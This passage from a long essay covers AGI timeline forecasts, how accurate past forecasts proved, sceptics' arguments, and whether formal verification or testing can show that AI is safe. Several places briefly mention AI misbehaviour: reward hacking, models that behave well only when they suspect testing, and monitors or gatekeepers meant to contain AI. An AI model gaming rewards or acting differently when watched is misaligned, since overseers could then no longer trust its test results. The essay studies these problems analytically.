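Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and five months for each doubling of the extra speed (uplift minus 1). The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, until May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys showed faster growth than he assumed. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed had doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after a correction for an unusually strong model. A doubling time of three and a half months moves the date to November 2027.

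The result depends far less on today's uplift than on the assumption that growth stays exponential until engineers are no longer needed. METR's study of programmers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Using 1.04 delays the automated coder only to spring 2030, because it makes the extra speed 25 times smaller, and exponential growth makes up a 25-fold difference in fewer than five doublings, or about 23 months. The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI speeds up research, which is one reason Kokotajlo's final median for the automated coder, November 2027, was earlier than the simple formula's.

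The group then revised its dates in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

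They estimated that date in several ways. Extrapolating "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do gives late 2027, and using self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was multiplying progress by 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the factor to have been 1.2 in May.

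Most of these methods start from Anthropic's data or from METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. An error there would shift their results in the same direction. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3. With four-fifths of the extra speed due to AI, the AI factor would then be about 1.24. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so most of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

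In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the revision was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their internal progress for months.

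### How good are the forecasters' records?

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over programming in 2027. Kokotajlo later said the group's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario was published. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the new model forecasts a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) gives the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the change as a delayed "doom timeline" and gave Kokotajlo's own estimate as "around 2030".

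*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. The April change came partly from new measurements, which showed that METR's trend had steepened and that newer models had kept to it. It also came partly from Kokotajlo's change of opinion. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80% success from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

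The group's median moved by about two years within eight months and could easily move again. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, and the group publishes its reasons. Its forecasts are also much more uncertain than the headlines suggest. In August, Lifland's 10% to 90% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

*AI 2027* can also be checked against events. In August its authors judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research, had lagged well behind the rest. Less than three months later, the group concluded from METR's report that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up grew very quickly or the earlier estimate was too low, and the public evidence does not fully settle which.

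Expert panels have mostly erred by underestimating AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In spring 2026, the institute's expert panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

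Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many such forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted faster progress than most, but he also underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

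Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In an AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert was bolder, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven or substantially help to by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, which could take years, but AI has also solved many less famous open problems.

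Todd had himself argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the record he describes supports his own position. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did, however, find that forecasters overestimated progress on one benchmark, possibly by chance. The record is quite different for forecasts about practical effects. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions, and of the five it had settled by September, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. Geoffrey Hinton's much older forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete also missed.

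Five prominent predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample, but they fit Todd's results. He suggests that what company leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. Amodei's forecast about code, for example, was late and still fell short at his own company, Anthropic, where Claude's share of new code had passed 80% by May 2026. Todd also says most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment so far. Benchmark scores have therefore risen faster than experts expected, while the world outside AI companies has changed more slowly than executives predicted.

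The median forecast for Metaculus's harder question has moved steadily earlier. A team of forecasters quoted by Hadshar said in 2022 that it had dropped by 15 years within months, to 2042. It was 2040 by 31 October 2022 and October 2032 in July 2026. Between those two dates, the median for the easier question barely changed, going from 2028 to August 2028. That forecast may prove accurate, but its stability may also reflect the question's odd set of tests, since nobody has much reason to put one system through all of them.

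### The case for later dates

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do and that METR's usual 50% success rate is too low a bar for real work. He is right about the success rate, but that alone doesn't mean AGI is far away. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 80% success has also been growing, so a stricter standard adds a delay of a year or two if the trend continues.

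The messiness of real work is harder to allow for. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at about 20 times METR's figure. Its author had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, the horizon was only a third to a half of METR's. If that gap stays the same, it delays progress on real work by only four to six months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. The author saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly, but Naam, writing later in the year with data from OpenAI and Google, finds that it keeps growing. A growing gap would mean that progress on real work follows a slower trend, and dates based on METR's trend would be years too early.

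Naam's evidence comes from actual use, which makes it the best current support for Marcus's argument. But it leaves out most of what METR saw, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and Naam hardly uses the data it has published. Progress at the two companies may also really have differed. Marcus's record is mixed. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast in July 2025 the kind of mathematical progress that followed, and Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Marcus also called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". That is still unsettled, because events have followed its early chapters fairly closely but its central event has not happened. In September 2026 he was still disputing that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and he has a good case under most of the definitions given earlier.

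Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a system trained to predict text does not acquire a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan by imagining the results of its actions, and that more training will not supply either. In September 2026 he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Some of his examples of what these models could not learn have proved wrong. In a 2022 podcast interview he doubted that any future text-trained model would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, but chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

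Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against LeCun's view, at least for small artificial worlds. Part of his objection doesn't apply to current models, which also learn from images, trial and error, and tool use. He could be right about text prediction and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. His argument is stronger for the abilities that current systems most clearly lack, such as learning a job over months and retaining what they learned.

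Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes better models from useful products, and products from adoption, which requires firms to reorganise and, in risky fields, to establish that a system is safe. They also think that many human skills can be learned only through feedback from real work, which comes only as fast as the work is done. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, expressing a similar view. He said in January 2026 that many people had pushed their forecasts later as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was, and that "enormous inertia" in the real world would delay any complete change in society.

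The absence of large effects on employment and output fits this account. The usual reply is that AI companies can put a new model to work on their own research as soon as they finish training it, without waiting for anyone else. That reply is convincing for programming and small experiments, but less so for medicine, law or management, where a model trained inside an AI company would have had little contact with the work. Adoption has not been uniformly slow, though. The panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

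Another reason to expect delay is the cost of computing power. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and computing, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because spending on training can't keep growing much faster than the economy forever and the one-off gain from moving computing power into reinforcement learning will run out. The AI Futures Project accepts the general point and includes the growth of computing power in its model.

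Better software may compensate for slower growth in hardware, since Anthropic, according to METR, sped up without faster growth in training compute. This is only a partial reply to Ord, because software research also uses computing power to test ideas, and METR looked for bottlenecks only twelve months ahead. Ord's prediction is untested because the slowdown he expects has not yet had time to appear.

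The last argument is about AI improving AI. Ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances, so research keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next one needs. If it adds less, the acceleration fades. Nobody has measured this balance well. One calculation in the November update, a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, reaches superintelligence in about a year only if we assume a "software-only singularity", in which better software sustains the acceleration without faster growth in hardware. Naam's doubts apply here too, because agents that struggle with untidy research tasks cannot take over the research. He published them after the AI Futures Project had moved its dates, so that revision did not persuade him.

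If METR is right, the sceptics who expected the loop to contribute little in 2026 seem to have been wrong about Anthropic. They may still be right about an intelligence explosion, which would require repeated speed-ups. Some sceptics come from inside the field. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's own forecast was unlikely to come true, and TechBullion reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, puts AGI about ten years away. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's trend was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading when the doubling time was seven months, but the argument is weaker now that the trend has sped up.

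### Definition, evidence and extrapolation

The definition of AGI can change forecasts greatly, as the two AI Impacts dates show. Hadshar reports another example from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey shortly afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when it was defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. The later survey question did not reward forecasters for accuracy, but its definition probably explains much of the difference.

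Different definitions of AGI do not explain why the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's are decades apart. The AI Futures milestone requires more skill, since it compares AI with top experts, while the panel's definition compares it with the 90th percentile. The panel's definition also limits cost and requires most members to agree that AGI exists. These conditions might add a few years to the panel's forecast, but neither could plausibly add twenty.

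Some of that gap arises because the forecasters answered at different times and so had different evidence. The panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's report, and the AI Impacts researchers answered in 2023. Experts revise their views, but slowly. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their forecast of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8. Forecasters who read the same reports also trust different parts of them. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on what METR found at Anthropic, and Naam on what OpenAI and Google measured in their own work.

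Most of the remaining disagreement comes from extrapolation, specifically how soon AGI would follow once AI becomes very good at software. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but expects AGI only around 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks automated research could get from that level of software ability to AGI within a few years. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, which means many experts who give a late date also allow some chance of an early one.

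Part of this dispute can be settled soon. Epoch AI found that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to predict higher benchmark scores, so results over the next year or two will favour one group over the other. It will also be clear at the end of 2027 whether a superhuman AI researcher exists. If one does, but AI does not surpass people in other professions within a few years, the panel will have been right that later progress would be slow, even though AI surpassed human AI researchers sooner than it expected.

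## Could anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Nobody has proved that any general-purpose AI system is safe, or shown that such a proof is impossible. The most developed plan for obtaining one is called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include the well-known computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

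They want more than tests because testers can miss serious failures. Evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The group sees bridge-building as a hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

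### Specification, world model and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three parts. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects of the system are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of what would follow from any action the system might take. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world or an upper limit on the chance that it will not. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

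| Grade | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against known science | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
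| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simpler properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
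| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Grades 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Grade 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Grade 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

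A strong guarantee needs a verifier of grade 8 or above. High grades in one column do not make up for low grades in another.

### From a water tank to an AGI

For example, suppose water enters a tank at up to 5 units a minute, and a pump removes 8 units a minute whenever the level is above 90. The level starts at or below 90, and the specification is that it never passes 95.

If the pump reacts instantly, the proof is short. Whenever the level is above 90, it falls by at least 8 − 5 = 3 units a minute. It therefore can't rise past 90, so it never passes 95.

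The five spare units become useful if the pump takes a reading only once a minute and stays on or off until the next one. If a reading is 90 or below, the pump stays off and at most 5 units enter, so the level is at most 95 a minute later. If the reading is above 90 but no higher than 95, the pump runs and the level falls by at least 3 units, to 92 or less. In both cases the level stays at or below 95 throughout the minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute.

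The specification here is grade 3 and the proof is grade 10. Dalrymple and colleagues put world models that engineers write by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, at grade 4 or 5. The proof covers an unlimited number of futures, which no set of tests could do, but only those in which the pump works and the inflow stays within its limit. If a flood brought in 9 units a minute, the tank would overflow even though the proof was still valid.

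The guarantee can allow for such errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, the specification holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if the chance of pump failure or flooding is one in a million each minute, the guaranteed chance of a safe year is only about 59%, compared with 99.95% if it is one in a billion.

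For an AGI, the counterpart of "95" would be an exact statement of human interests. That is harder to write than the tank's single limit, because people's interests include health, freedom, income and much else, and people disagree about them. Dalrymple and colleagues find it hard to specify even a much smaller requirement, that a chatbot never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable substitute for harm, but that would risk reward hacking.

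For an AGI, the equivalent of the tank's equation would be a model of everything its actions could affect, including people. The group doubts that anyone could build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, and notes that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest leaving human behaviour unspecified and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour within a broad set.

The tank example already works this way, since nobody had to predict the inflow and the proof required only that it stay at or below 5. But human behaviour has no limit comparable to a pipe's maximum flow. If the model includes everything people might do with what the AGI tells them, some sequence of events will always end in harm, and no useful system could be proved safe. If the model excludes some behaviour, a persuasive AGI might bring that behaviour about.

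Proofs are therefore more plausible for some of an AGI's outputs than for the AGI itself. Suppose an AGI designs controllers for a power grid, and the grid's operators accept only designs with a proof that the grid will stay stable. The proof protects the grid whatever the AGI's goals are, as long as the model of the grid is right. It gives no protection when the same AGI advises a minister or runs a company, because nobody can write the specification for those jobs.

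### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that a proof of safety is mathematically impossible. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. Even with a perfect test of whether each output is acceptable, no general procedure could decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would pass.

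Suppose a perfect safety checker existed. We could take any program and write an AI that runs it, then does something harmful as soon as it stops. The AI is safe only if the program never stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether the program stops. This would work for every program, which contradicts Turing's result. Melo and colleagues also describe an AI that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the checker's verdict.

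The theorem is about procedures that must work for *every* program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no general procedure can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator. Yet engineers build reliable calculators, because they choose a design they can show is correct and ignore the countless programs whose behavior nobody could determine.

Melo and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI. Developers would start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with its own proof. The approach offers little help with existing neural networks, because training does not select for networks that are easy to prove things about.

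Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every case, but there are far too many cases to do this in practice. A network with an input of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible inputs.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter. A judging program examines each output, and the system replaces any that fails with a harmless default. Such a system provably never produces an output that the judge rejects. But the judge has to contain the full definition of acceptable behaviour, which nobody knows how to write.

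The filter is also harder to apply to AI agents, which work in a loop and may take thousands of steps. A guarantee about each output does not automatically cover their combined effect, and a loop that never ends may never produce a final result to judge. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes forcing every system to stop after a set number of steps. This would make it possible in principle to determine whether a system is aligned, but a system that always stops can still be misaligned.

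*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) concludes from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any AI powerful enough to be an AGI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is true, safety might still be provable. Programmers can prove that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can predict every move it will make.

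### Can people predict a more intelligent system?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that Rice's theorem leaves room for safe systems, but they think an AGI would differ importantly from a calculator. In their essay for the funder Open Philanthropy's contest on views about AI, they argue that an intelligent system cannot know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out until it has deliberated, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. A workable method of predicting whether the system is safe would, they say, have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run the method on itself and learn the result in advance. Since they hold that this is impossible, they conclude that no such method can exist.

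The argument is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee can limit which decisions take effect without predicting what a system will decide, as the rules of chess do for a chess program. The claim about deliberation is also doubtful. Before choosing what to cook for guests, a person can already be certain of not poisoning them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that they have no argument from first principles for the claim and rely on its intuitive plausibility.

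Their better point is that a language model's developers would have to show that it belongs to the limited class of systems that people can prove things about. This can't be assumed, because a language model with somewhere to store data can in principle carry out any computation.

### Proofs about the physical world

Engineers have used formal verification, which means proving that a program or circuit meets a specification, for decades. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* treats their experience as a reason to doubt that the method can guarantee AI safety. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself or the effects of a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions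 have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson considers what it would take to prove that a given DNA sequence is harmless to people. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell. They used a simplified cell of two billion atoms to make the task manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may affect it over years. An accurate simulation would also need detailed measurements of a real body. When Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data came to 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher at Anthropic, also calls the biological proposals "wildly past the state of the art" in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

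A reader of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that Dickson is attacking a more ambitious plan than the one in the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences doesn't need a model of the human body. The objection is fair to the paper's example, but the proof is possible because it covers only the sequences on the list, and an AGI might design a pathogen that isn't on it.

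Dalrymple and colleagues have a broader answer to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, which requires that sufficiently accurate models of the world be possible. I find this only half convincing as an argument about timing, because the accurate model might first exist inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can read. A safety proof also demands more than a plan does, because it has to cover every course of events that could end badly, while a plan succeeds if one course of events goes as expected.

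Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, rely on a different asymmetry, which is that finding a proof is much harder than checking it. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check every step of a proof, however long it is. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, and would need to understand only the checker. This answers the worry that nobody could follow a proof about a system more intelligent than its makers.

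The checker cannot determine whether the specification is the right one. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting routine and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker would accept the proof. An AI that is good at finding proofs could find loopholes like this one just as easily, so people would still have to read every specification closely.

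In his first reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points. He thinks they matter less than they would in ordinary times, because AI systems will become much better at mathematics over the coming decade and people will face much more powerful adversaries. Dickson agrees that AI will help to find proofs but expects much less help with modelling, where experts have already worked for millions of hours. He thinks the necessary help would come only from superintelligence, which would be too late.

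AI has improved at mathematics faster than nearly all forecasters expected, which supports Omohundro's position on finding proofs. Dickson still has the stronger case on modelling. A computer can check a proof without physical experiments, but researchers have to test a model of a virus against living things, which takes time.

### What people have proved so far

Most direct proofs about neural networks concern small changes to one input. A typical proof shows that no slight alteration to a particular photograph of a stop sign will make the network misread it. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* says such methods can handle networks of up to about a million neurons in specialised cases. The page is unsigned, so the figure is only a rough guide.

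Much of the difficulty comes from the number of cases a proof must cover. In a common type of network, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input. If 60 neurons could be in either state, there are up to 2^60 combinations, or about a billion billion. Verification programs can rule out many of these at once, but in the worst case the work grows very quickly with the size of the network. Even if a proof of this kind succeeded for a frontier model, it would establish only that similar inputs produce similar outputs.

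Another approach replaces the network with a program that is easier to verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its method and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then used the Dafny language to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and a short method, and much of what a chatbot does may have neither.

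The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, is looking for what it calls heuristic arguments, explanations that are weaker than proofs but still come from examining how a network works. A proof has to rule out every exception, but someone making a heuristic argument can assume that events are unrelated until a connection is found, and then revise the estimate.

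Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous output in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss about one dangerous output in a million. In a heuristic argument, we would start from that estimate and raise it if we found that the same kind of output gets past both monitors. If nobody notices the connection, the estimate could be up to a thousand times too low.

ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in tests, and to recognise when a network produces a familiar-looking answer for an unfamiliar reason. The second aim is directly relevant to models that behave well only when they suspect they are being tested. But this is mainly theoretical research on small networks, and it does not yet provide a reliable estimate of the chance of failure for a frontier model.

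Bengio's approach also gives up certainty, by training a neural network to estimate the probabilities of many competing theories of the world. The system can then report doubt where a single learned model might be confidently wrong. Its estimates should improve with more computing power, but they would become correct only with unlimited computing. That is grade 6 on the verifier scale, so they would be useful evidence but not a strong guarantee. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing "Scientist AI", which would monitor and restrain AI agents. LawZero received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026 (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

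### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has allocated £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, directed it when it began that year. He planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that releases only verified outputs.

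The plan has changed a good deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a project to train specialised AI for the programme. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary frontier models would soon be able to do much of that work. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems too. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

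Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She says the programme has moved £18 million into tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, software and proofs. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and emphasises making society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

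Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal verification has already worked there. Researchers proved the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, and it withstood sustained attacks by expert testers when running on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The main obstacle has been labour, because the effort of writing proofs rises steeply with program size. AI may remove much of that labour. Ammann draws on research that includes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by trial and error to prove olympiad problems in a language that a computer can check.

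Training on such proofs also makes reward hacking harder, because a proof must hold in every case, not only the tested ones. But this doesn't prevent errors in how the specification is worded, so Ammann expects people to focus on checking specifications and assumptions.

For systems that include neural networks, the programme is pursuing "neural certificates". A certificate is a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property to be proved. In the tank example, the certificate is the statement "every reading is at or below 95". Once someone proposes it, a checker needs to consider only two cases. Nobody could write the certificate by hand for a network that controls a power grid, so researchers train a second network to produce one and then check that certificate separately.

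Ammann also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open research problem. The objection is that a buyer may have a valid proof about a machine and still not know whether their machine is the one the proof describes. A chatbot user has even less information, because the model runs on somebody else's computers.

These changes make the programme more likely to produce something useful by 2027, but they move it further from a guarantee about AGI. Its proofs will mostly concern things that AI systems make or control, such as firewalls. A verified firewall could help to contain an AI that is good at breaking into computers, but it would not show what the AI was trying to do, or protect people from what the AI might persuade them to do. The programme also depends to some extent on AI alignment, which it cannot prove. Ammann says that how useful AI is in this work still depends on how reliable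 and aligned it is, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

Dalrymple does not expect general guarantees to come soon enough. In January 2026, while still director, he said that people could not assume advanced AI systems were reliable. The science needed to justify that assumption was "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. As the next best thing, he recommended controlling the systems and limiting the damage. He has since lowered his estimate of the risk of human extinction, which is a separate question from whether a proof will exist.

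His view of the timing deserves weight because he had designed the main British attempt to produce such guarantees and had good reason to want it to succeed. But his view also depends on his forecast for AI. He told the Guardian that within five years machines could plausibly do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people. He also expected AI to automate a full day of research work by late 2026, and by October OpenAI's figures for its own agents partly supported that prediction.

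If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right and AGI arrives around 2050, researchers will have about twenty years longer than Dalrymple expects. The extra time would help a great deal with finding proofs and somewhat with modelling the physical world. It might help little with the specification, because people disagree about what their interests are and faster mathematics will not settle that disagreement.

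## How much assurance can testing give?

Testing can show that an AI system rarely fails on the kinds of tasks its testers set, but not that its failure rate is as low as engineers require of aircraft or reactors. Test results also become weaker evidence once a model can tell a test from real use.

### The limit on clean tests

If a system passes all *n* independent tests, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

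A system that passes all 10,000 tests could therefore still fail in up to 3 of every 10,000 actions. At a billion actions a day, that would be up to 300,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone couldn't show that.

Engineers of safety-critical software studied the limits of testing decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a standard ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that just met this standard would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 copies running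 at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%. Anyone who claims much more must have had strong grounds for confidence before the tests began.

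Copies of a model are cheap to run, which gives AI developers an advantage over aircraft makers. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But a person or program has to recognise the failures. If the grader catches only a fraction *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*), so a grader that misses nine failures in ten makes the bound ten times weaker. The tests also have to be independent, so a million runs of the same few scenarios don't count as a million tests.

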